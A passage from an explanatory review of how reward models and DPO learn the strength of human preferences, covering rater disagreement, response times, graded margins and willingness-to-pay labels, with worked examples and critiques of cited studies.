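where *d* is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. A single label can't show whether the preferred answer would win 60% or 99% of the time. Fitting a reward model to that label alone would push the margin between the two answers' scores towards infinity. Fitting the whole dataset limits the margin, because the same model has to score every other answer too.

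Suppose 1,000 pairs of answers, each to a different prompt, differ mainly in politeness, and the politer answer wins 750 times. The reward model that best fits these results gives politeness a margin of about 1.10, and it can apply that margin to pairs nobody has compared. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), standard training depends entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn the strength of preferences.

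By generalising across comparisons, a reward model can estimate how reliably a quality wins. If politeness wins 75% of the time and brevity 60%, and raters are about equally erratic in judging both, then politeness probably matters more to them. But win rates don't show which of two qualities matters more when both win nearly every time. A response with a factual error may lose 99% of its comparisons whether it is a film review or advice about drug doses. Although the words "drug dose" are in the reward model's input, its training data would not lead it to penalise the error there more heavily.

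The sizes of these margins matter because the language model learns to raise its average score. If a spelling error and a medical error lower the score by the same amount, fixing one spelling error makes up for introducing one medical error.

### One undecided person or five decided ones

The inconsistency discussed so far comes from one person changing her mind. In practice, developers pool labels from many people, who disagree with each other for reasons other than noise.

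Suppose each of the five residents compares an open street with a closed one and always gives the same answer. Ana, Ben and Cy choose open, and Dee and Eve choose closed. 60% of the pooled labels favour opening, which gives a margin of 0.41. Like the ballot result, this margin reflects only how many residents chose each option, yet a single resident who slightly preferred an open street would produce the same figure.

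Oddly, the result improves if the residents choose inconsistently. The table shows how often they would choose an open street if they all had the same noise scale.

| Noise scale (units of wellbeing) | Ana, Ben, Cy | Dee, Eve | All five | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 1 | 88% | 1% | 53% | +0.12 |
| 2 | 73% | 8% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 10 | 55% | 38% | 48% | −0.08 |

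The logistic curve is almost straight in the middle and almost flat at the ends. When every gap is small compared with the noise, each person's choices depart from 50% roughly in proportion to the gap, so the pooled share reflects the total. When the gaps are large, each person's choices are close to 0% or 100%, and caring more makes little difference. The improvement also requires similar noise on both sides. If Dee and Eve had a noise scale of 10 and the others had one of 2, the pooled share would be 59% and the street would open.

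In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much wellbeing can be lost because the curve flattens at its ends. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same noise scale, but that people's values differ. If one person repeated each comparison many times, the results would reveal that person's values, except for where zero lies. But single comparisons from many different people don't reveal the average values, even with unlimited data.

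The proof uses a small, intense minority. Suppose about 9% of people prefer one answer to all the others by five times the noise scale, and everyone else prefers each of the others to it by a fifth of the noise scale. The minority's favourite then wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data don't distinguish it from the others, even though its average value is about 2.5 times theirs.

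If β is the largest possible gap divided by the noise scale, and there are many options, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee an average value closer to the best possible than a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This factor is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10. RLHF can do worse, with a factor of at least about β when β is large. These worst cases don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses, but they show that collecting more labels of the same kind won't solve the problem.

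Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by modeling raters who differ in ways the data don't record. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that reduces to majority rule when there are only two options.

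A hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms students who can't afford college without a grant.

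Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the learned order matches the order of average values if raters' values vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. The street example doesn't meet this requirement, because opening the street gives three people a small gain and two a large loss. The researchers also see a possible advantage in giving extreme preferences less weight, as do some defenders of the equal ballot.

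As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can therefore use the method to detect hidden disagreement, but not to find out which side cares more.

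### Evidence that inconsistency tracks strength

The best defence of the Bradley-Terry approach is that people choose more consistently when the gap in value between the options is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe this in *Time Will Tell* as one of the most robust facts in psychology. Researchers first found it in experiments with right answers, such as which of two sounds is louder, and later in matters of taste, such as favourite colours.

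In a 1951 study, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people bets that they could accept or refuse. They assumed that a person who accepted a bet about half the time was indifferent to it, and used those bets to estimate how much the person valued different sums of money. When they checked these estimates against the remaining bets, they found that people sometimes chose the option with the lower estimated value, but did so less often as the difference in value between the options grew.

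A small study suggests that the same holds for answers from language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" rather than "slightly better".

Two decent answers to the same question are often hard to tell apart, so in many comparisons the win rate gives some information about the strength of the preference. This defence of binary comparisons is weakest for serious errors that everybody notices, where strength also matters most.

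The Bradley-Terry model also requires raters' inconsistency to be random. Ghafouri and colleagues removed raters whose inconsistency was not random, and this flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If raters without a real opinion tend to tick the same box, the model treats their habit as a preference.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that choice frequencies prove nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. Suppose a person prefers the first of two flats by 2 units on 60% of days, and the second by 5 units on the other 40%. She usually chooses the first, but on average the second is worth 0.8 units more to her. Her feelings on different days follow the same pattern as the five residents' opinions.

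### What response times add

People also tend to decide faster when the gap is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this second regularity to replace assumptions about the noise with data. Let *p* be the share of choices for option *x*, and let *F*(*x*, *t*) and *F*(*y*, *t*) be the shares of choices for *x* and for *y* that people make within *t* seconds. If

*F*(*y*, *t*) ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × *F*(*x*, *t*) for every *t*,

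then *x* is worth at least as much as *y* on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The condition rules out the possibility that choices for *y* are less common but come from much larger gaps, because such choices would be fast.

In the street vote, *p* is 0.6, so the multiplier is 1.5. If Dee and Eve answer within two seconds and the others take four, the condition fails, because after three seconds all the votes for a closed street are in and none of the votes for an open one are. The council then has a reason to distrust the headcount, but not proof that it should keep the street closed. If Dee and Eve are slower than the others, the condition holds and supports opening the street. Both conclusions assume that strength of preference affects everyone's speed in the same way, but Dee might answer sooner than Ana because she reads faster.

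If noise is also symmetrical, response times can predict choices that nobody has observed. Someone who quickly chooses an apple over crisps but hesitates before choosing a biscuit over crisps would probably choose the apple over the biscuit. The right measure of speed is the time within which she makes a fraction 1/(2*p*) of her choices for the apple, where *p* is the probability that she chooses it over crisps. At *p* = 75%, that fraction is the fastest two thirds. The cut-off is the time that a gap of exactly the true size would take, because symmetrical noise makes the perceived gap exceed the true gap half the time, and those are her fastest choices for the apple.

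This method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks, according to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. They then tried it on two sets of choices between gambles, where it predicted 76% and 72% correctly. The best of the standard methods, which use choices alone, predicted 60% and 59%. To predict how often a person would choose each gamble, they had to assume that noise takes the same form in every comparison, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and the method then lost its advantage over the standard ones.

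Response times are most useful when everyone makes the same choice. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) offered 61 people a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50, and 44 refused. The refusals alone couldn't show who disliked losses most. But people who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses, as measured by all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. In other experiments on gambles, waiting for money and sharing with a stranger, the researchers took a few questions that most people answered the same way and looked only at those who gave that answer. The correlations between their speed and their measured preferences ranged from 0.37 to 0.84.

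Slow choices were also less stable. In one experiment with gambles, choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices they repeated.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of decisions, explains why speed helps. A person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and then she decides. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap *d*, with random noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with boundaries at +½ and −½. The chance of ending at the better option is then 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. This probability flattens out as the gap grows, but the average end point divided by the average time equals *d* however large the gap is.

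| Gap *d* | Chooses the better option | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |

Increasing the gap from 5 to 10 barely changes the choices, but it halves the response time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a related result for reward models that are weighted sums of an answer's features. The error in the learned rewards grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the model learns from choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. Their experiments with preferences between images supported the theory.

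Results for text have been less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to give larger margins to comparisons made faster. They compared times only within each rater, so that naturally quick readers wouldn't seem to care more. In simulations, this method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data. But response times didn't help on MultiPref, a real dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength of preference.

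The researchers had more success on the same dataset when they gave larger margins to pairs on which the four raters agreed more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 3 percentage points. But agreement still reflects only how many raters prefer an answer, so it can help a reward model predict which answer people prefer without showing how much they care.

Konovalov and Krajbich warn that most of their participants' decisions took only one to three seconds, and that complexity also affects speed. A slow answer can reflect careful thought rather than near-indifference. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, response times might therefore make the preference for correct spelling look stronger than the preference for a safe dose, because a rater can spot a misspelt word at a glance but may need a minute to work out that a recommended dose is dangerous.

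## Asking raters how much better one answer is

Response times are indirect evidence of how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. A simpler method is to ask the rater in a graded comparison, where the rater picks the better of two answers and says how much better it is, for example "slightly" or "much". Unlike a rating of a single answer, this grade describes the difference between the two answers.

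### Subtracting a margin

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". To use these grades, Meta's researchers changed the usual logistic loss to

−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* − *m*)))),

where *d* is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, and *m* is a margin that depends on the grade. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a second set a third as large.

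Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one. The table shows the loss under the larger margins and how fast it falls as the gap between the scores widens.

| Grade | Margin *m* | Loss at *d* = 2 | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Better | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

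Without margins, every pair would have the values in the first row. Adding margins makes training push about six times as hard on a pair in the top grade as it otherwise would.

The margin acts as a soft minimum for the gap. The loss keeps falling as *d* rises past *m*, so it is close to zero when a reward model scores the preferred answer 10 points above the other, even if the rater said "slightly better".

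The margin also adds to the gap implied by the win rate instead of multiplying it. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the spelling correction. Suppose the better answer wins 99% of comparisons in both cases, and raters always say "slightly better" about the spelling and "significantly better" about the medical advice. Both fitted gaps are 4.60 without margins, and margins of 1 and 3 raise them to 5.60 and 7.60. The medical correction now has the larger gap, but it still counts for only about 1.4 times as much as the spelling correction.

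In Meta's tests, the margins helped a little. The reward model agreed with raters on 62.5% of pairs without margins, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. On pairs where raters marked the strongest preference, the large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. They also pushed scores towards two extremes. The researchers thought this might be a problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

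Developers can use the same loss without asking for grades. *UltraFeedback* (2023) sets the margin to the difference between two answers' ratings.

### Training the language model directly

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) explains how DPO works and adds a margin to it.

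In standard RLHF, the language model earns a reward *r* for each answer but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting version. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance gives an answer *y* the probability

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where π₀(*y*) is the starting probability and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

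*r*(*y*) = β × ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β × ln *Z*.

*Z* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The gap *d* between two answers then depends only on how much training has changed their probabilities. DPO puts this *d* into the ordinary logistic loss and adjusts the language model itself. If β is 0.5 and training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by eight, *d* is 0.5 × ln 8, or about 1.04.

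Amini and colleagues subtract an offset from *d*, just as Meta subtracted a margin. With β at 0.5, the relative likelihood must rise 7.4-fold for *d* to reach an offset of 1, and about 400-fold for an offset of 3. They usually set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the two answers' scores, which shrinks large differences. On a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0, as in ordinary DPO, and a six-point difference gives 1.79.

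The offset helped most when data were scarce. In an experiment on toxic text, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO came closer to the offset version. A classifier supplied the scores, so the offsets reflected exactly what the researchers wanted to reduce.

Human scores gave a less clear result. Amini and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using people's ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts and chose the offset version's between 48% and 62% of the time, depending on how much randomness was used to generate them.

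### Ratings and grades on the same answers

These studies don't show whether grades are more useful than ratings, because each used only one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same answers. Raters scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

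The grade correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness between the two answers. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the ratings, which they call regression, and others on the comparisons. Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss and Meta's version, they tried multiplying the plain loss by the grade:

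−*m* × ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))).

This has the same effect as counting a "much better" pair three times. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 tasks.

| Training method | Trained from scratch | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin subtracted | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss multiplied by grade | 92.7 | 93.7 |

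Multiplying the loss by the grade gained 1.2 points over the plain loss when training from scratch and 1.0 point when training after regression. Subtracting a margin gained nothing from scratch and 0.3 points after regression. When Wang and colleagues retrained their 93.7 model without 42 prompts that overlapped with the test, it scored 93.3. They had also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which makes differences this small harder to trust.

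Grades made even less difference to the finished chatbot. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests, the three corresponding versions of DPO had win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

Coarse labels of absolute quality have had similarly small effects. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts how likely an answer is to earn each rating on a fixed scale. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" changed its average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the model's size.

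### Grades on the street

The choice between subtracting and multiplying matters much more when raters disagree. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy say an open street is slightly better, and Dee and Eve say a closed one is much better. A reward model trained on all five answers would learn the following gap.

| Loss | Score of open minus closed | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | +0.41 | open |
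| Margins of 1 and 3 subtracted | +0.40 | open |
| Loss multiplied by 1 and 3 | −0.69 | closed |

Subtracting a margin barely changes the result, because the push from any one comparison cannot exceed 1. Even if Dee and Eve's margin were a million, the gap would be +0.31 and the street would open. Multiplying the loss removes this limit, so Dee's answer can count three times as much as Ana's. The street then stays closed if "much better" counts more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better".

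Dee's and Eve's votes might be left out of the data, though. Before training, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades for each pair of answers, to remove outliers. In the street example, those are the three mild votes for opening. The filter makes sense if everyone is applying the same guidelines and an unusual grade is probably a mistake, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a minority cares more.

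### A noise scale for each prompt

HelpSteer3, a later dataset from Nvidia, also uses three grades but is about five times as large. After removing ties, it has 36,299 training comparisons on 22,756 prompts. Khorasani and colleagues used it to test their method of giving each prompt its own noise scale, *q*. They tried two ways of combining the scale with the margin:

- Subtract the margin first: (*d* − *m*)/*q*
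- Divide by the scale first: *d*/*q* − *m*

The logistic loss then uses this result in place of *d*. If *d* is 4, *m* is 3 and *q* is 2, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives −1. With the first formula, the model reaches the margin when *d* is 3, however noisy the prompt, while with the second, *d* has to be 6 when *q* is 2. Subtracting first suits raters who say "much better" when the gap in value is large, and dividing first suits raters who say it when the gap is large relative to the noise.

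A known margin can help separate the noise scale from the gap, which plain choices can't do. But one pair of answers is not enough. If the first formula gives 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 3, the scale could be 1 and the gap 3.5, or the scale could be 10 and the gap 8.

With three answers, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If the margins don't add up in the same way, we can work out the scale from the difference. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the formula's results for the first two pairs and subtracting its result for the third cancels the gaps and leaves 1/*q*. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and we couldn't work out *q*.

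Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the results of the formula determine the scale exactly when the answers cannot each be given a single number so that every margin is the difference between two of those numbers. A single pair never determines the scale, because its margin *m* is the difference between *m* and 0.

None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 meets the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 do. Even for those 12, researchers would need the exact results of the formula, which the raters' labels don't provide.

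The researchers therefore estimate the scale by pooling prompts. They train five helper models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure the gaps each one gives between answers it has not trained on. A small network then learns to predict a scale between ½ and 2 from features of the prompt. Finally, the researchers train the main model with that scale held fixed.

A separate reward model evaluated the method by comparing each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The table shows how often the new model won, for versions with 8 billion parameters. The length adjustment divides the change in an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens (words or word fragments).

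| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Margin and scale, dividing first | 54.50% | 53.31% |
| Margin and scale, subtracting first | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Margin and length adjustment | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Margin, scale (subtracting first) and length adjustment | 68.00% | 65.31% |
| SimPO, which uses no grades | 61.00% | 58.94% |

The full method did best, beating the version without a learned scale in 57.69% of direct comparisons. The grades' contribution is less clear. SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for length but ignores grades, did better on the 800 prompts than every version except the full one. Khorasani and colleagues did not test the full method with the grades removed, and they trained each 8-billion-parameter model only once.

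The researchers point out that the learned scale could also reflect the difficulty of a prompt or the errors of the helper models. In a side experiment, they trained a network to predict from the prompt how much raters' grades would vary. Its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual variation, but a smaller model trained with the resulting scale still beat ordinary DPO 56% of the time on the 400 prompts.

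Win rates and RewardBench accuracy also count every pair equally, whether the answers differ only by a comma or one of them recommends a dangerous dose. A method could therefore get the serious cases right more often and barely improve its score.

### How far apart the grades are

Margins of 1, 2 and 3 assume that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better". The ratings in HelpSteer2 offer some support for this assumption. Slight preferences most often came with a one-point difference in helpfulness, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of three or four points. But the raters had just scored both answers, so they may have based their preference ratings on those scores. The points on the helpfulness scale may also be unevenly spaced.

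Meta's results suggest that the gap between the top two grades is the largest. Without margins, its reward model agreed with raters on 54.5%, 59.8%, 66.9% and 79.1% of pairs, from the lowest grade to the highest. In log-odds, these figures are 0.18, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.33, so the last gap is about twice the one before it. This is a rough check, because a model's accuracy also depends on how well it has learned to recognise each kind of difference.

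Meta compared two sets of margins, and Khorasani and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Both teams kept the steps between margins equal and changed only their overall size, so their experiments don't show whether the steps should be equal.

A better test would use three answers to the same prompt. If the grades are equally spaced and raters call A "slightly better" than B and B "slightly better" than C, they should call A "better" than C, which is the next grade up. The training data can't show whether raters follow this pattern, because only one prompt in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 has comparisons of all three pairs.

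Even if the steps are equal, the top grade has no upper limit. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters should choose "much better" whenever one answer is correct and the other isn't, so a wrong date in a film review and a wrong drug dose both get a margin of 3.

### A large gap or a confident choice

A rater may also use a grade to say how sure she is. Suppose she compares two answers about mixing medicines and thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is safe and the second dangerous, and a 40% chance of the reverse. If the safe answer is 100 units better, the first answer is better by 20 units on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). She might still call it only "slightly better", because she could easily be wrong. If she grades by confidence, she would therefore give this pair a smaller margin than a pair that differs by one misspelt word, where she is sure which answer is better.

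Meta's lowest grade mixes the size of the gap ("negligibly better") with the rater's confidence ("unsure"). Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, raters mostly judge the size of the difference, but Wang and colleagues treated average grades near zero as a sign of low confidence and left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Raters who were all sure but disagreed with each other could equally produce that average.

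Khorasani and colleagues tested whether grades predict agreement between raters in HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's vote, kept the cases in which all the other raters preferred the same answer, and checked whether that vote matched theirs. When the others' average grade was between 1 and 1.5, it matched 96.35% of the time. When the average was higher, it matched in all 3,929 cases.

Perfect agreement on that scale is suspicious, and filtering may explain it. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed pairs if the three most similar grades differed by more than two points. If Nvidia filtered HelpSteer3 the same way, the data would almost never contain a vote for the other answer alongside two grades that averaged 2 or more.

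Other evidence supports this without relying on that filter. Meta found that its raters agreed more often about pairs with larger differences, and the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their "much better" choices more consistently. But people agree more when the choice is easy as well as when the gap is large. To separate the two, developers could ask raters how sure they are and, separately, how much it would matter if they were right.

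## Asking raters what a better answer is worth in money

The distance between grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" is unknown. Dollar amounts at least come in equal units, and they have no upper limit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters for the most they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They also argue that developers need this kind of information.

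### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum's argument rests on a theorem about a developer who wants the best model from a feasible set. Her preferences over models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Her data record which of two answers she prefers, for any number of prompts. The theorem is that no training method using only such data can pick a most preferred model for every feasible set and all preferences that satisfy these conditions.

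The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a health question and model B to a film question. Two developers agree on which answers are better but have different priorities.

| | Health question | Film question | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | A better by 10 | B better by 1 | A, by 9 |
| Second developer | A better by 1 | B better by 10 | B, by 9 |

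Both developers label A's answer as better on health and B's as better on film, so their data are identical. A method given identical data must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Labelling more pairs doesn't help, because the developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related result, that anonymous binary labels from many raters reveal which way the raters lean overall on each question but not some distinctions about what their disagreement means. In both cases the limit comes from the data, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

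The theorem matters in practice only if training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### Choices that would reveal the priorities

According to the paper's abstract, no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can reliably find the preferred model. This claim is broader than the theorem, which covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A choice between whole models, or between packages of answers, is also ordinal and would reveal each developer's priorities.

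Lotteries would also measure how much more one improvement matters than another. Suppose the first developer can have either the film answer improved for certain or the health answer improved with probability *p*. She is indifferent when *p* is 1/10, so the health improvement is worth ten times as much to her. The lottery has to involve both prompts, because gambles among answers to the health question only compare the gaps between those answers. The two developers could agree about all of those gambles and still disagree about how much health matters relative to film.

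What the usual data lack is therefore a common unit across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of scores represent the same preferences over models exactly when

*r′*(*x*, *y*) = *a* × *r*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *a* is positive. The zero *b*(*x*) can differ from prompt to prompt, because every model has to answer every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model leaves the same zero undetermined, and this does no harm. But the unit *a* must be the same for all prompts, and comparisons within prompts can't ensure that.

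Raters could also say which of two improvements is larger, without putting a number on either. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of the gaps determines utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The result requires a rich set of options, because knowing that the health improvement is the largest of three doesn't show whether it outweighs the other two together.

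### Fitting scores to dollars

Whitfill and Slocum change the training loss. If *d* is the score of one answer minus the score of the other, and *w* is the rater's WTP to move from the second to the first, the loss is

(*d* − *w*)².

One tested version, called cardinal DPO, calculates *d* as ordinary DPO does. Its loss is zero when *d* equals *w* and, unlike the logistic loss with a margin, rises again if *d* exceeds *w*. If raters price a medical correction at $100 and a spelling correction at 20 cents, a perfect fit preserves the 500-to-1 ratio.

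They prove that choosing the model with the highest average score then gives the most preferred feasible model, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The value of a model is the sum of the values of its answers, so a good answer to one prompt is worth the same whatever the model does on the others.
- Preferences are quasi-linear in money, so a dollar is worth the same at every amount.
- Each stated WTP equals the true gap.
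- The data cover every prompt and every pair of answers.

The first assumption fails if one dangerous answer makes a user stop trusting all the others. The last assumption can't hold in practice because a model can produce more answers than anyone could label, so the result again depends on how well training generalises.

The theorem also assumes that all the amounts express one person's preferences. If a model were trained on the WTP of all five residents of the street, the best fit would be their average, (3 × 100 − 2 × 50)/5 = +$40. The street would open, as it does when the council adds up dollars.

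### The CardinalPrefs data

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labelers. The answers they compared came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labelers reported that stating an amount made each comparison take about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

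Two examples suggest that the amounts reflect, to some extent, how much better one answer is than another. One labeler valued replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a real answer about data structures at 6.34. In the other example, the value was only 0.13 for the more formal and informative of two accurate answers about the phrase "nuclear family".

The researchers also compared how well the two training methods predicted WTP for pairs outside the training data. Cardinal DPO's mean squared error was 56% smaller. But this measure favours cardinal DPO, which is trained to minimise squared error in WTP. Ordinary DPO isn't trained on the amounts, so its error could be large just because its scores are on a different scale. Comparing how well each method ranked the pairs by WTP would have been fairer.

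The Bradley-Terry model makes the errors logistic when someone judges the same pair repeatedly, but it doesn't specify how the gaps between answers vary from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore wrong to say it implies that WTP values should follow a logistic distribution. They report that the real values have a sharper peak and thinner tails.

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 3. A chart of the gaps would show two spikes, even though every choice could follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. To test the model, researchers would have to repeat comparisons and check whether the better answer wins as often as raters' willingness to pay for it predicts. The spelling and medical example is a better argument against relying on win rates.

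### Choosing between two models

The first experiment compared both methods with people's preferences over whole models. To keep this manageable, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers chose the better answer to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay for it, and said which model they preferred overall. Each training method then produced a blend of the two models, which the researchers counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred.

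Let *d* be the score gap in favour of model A, which is the same on all three prompts because one number sets the blend. Cardinal DPO minimises the squared error, which is smallest when *d* is the average WTP for A's answers, counting WTP for B's answers as negative. Ordinary DPO minimises the logistic loss, which is smallest when 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) equals the share of prompts that A wins. Cardinal DPO therefore favours the model with the higher total WTP, while ordinary DPO favours the model that wins most of the three prompts.

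Cardinal DPO, which adds up dollars, picked the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, while ordinary DPO, which follows the majority vote, did so in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. Those counts add up to 60, which is 12 more than the number of cases, so 12 cases must be ties that counted as correct for both. Without the ties, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

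This is the best evidence in the paper because it tests what the theorem is about. It also shows that the majority vote usually gives the right answer, as it does in elections when the stakes on each side are similar. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results. And if the same labeler priced the three improvements and then compared the models, she could have decided by adding up her own prices.

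### Training a chatbot

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced people with a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two answers' scores, while ordinary DPO used only which answer scored higher.

Cardinal DPO improved the average score by 50% more than ordinary DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. The researchers conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as much of it. But 2,000 steps is a seventh of 14,000, not a tenth, and the labels contained no errors. The same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiment shows how much perfect information about the gaps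 in quality between answers would help, but no human labeler can provide information that accurate.

The third experiment used the real judgments. The researchers tested whether each trained model ranked new pairs of answers as the labelers had, then weighted the pairs by willingness to pay or by importance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rated the importance of the difference in each pair and classified it as substance or style.

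| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the better answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by WTP | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

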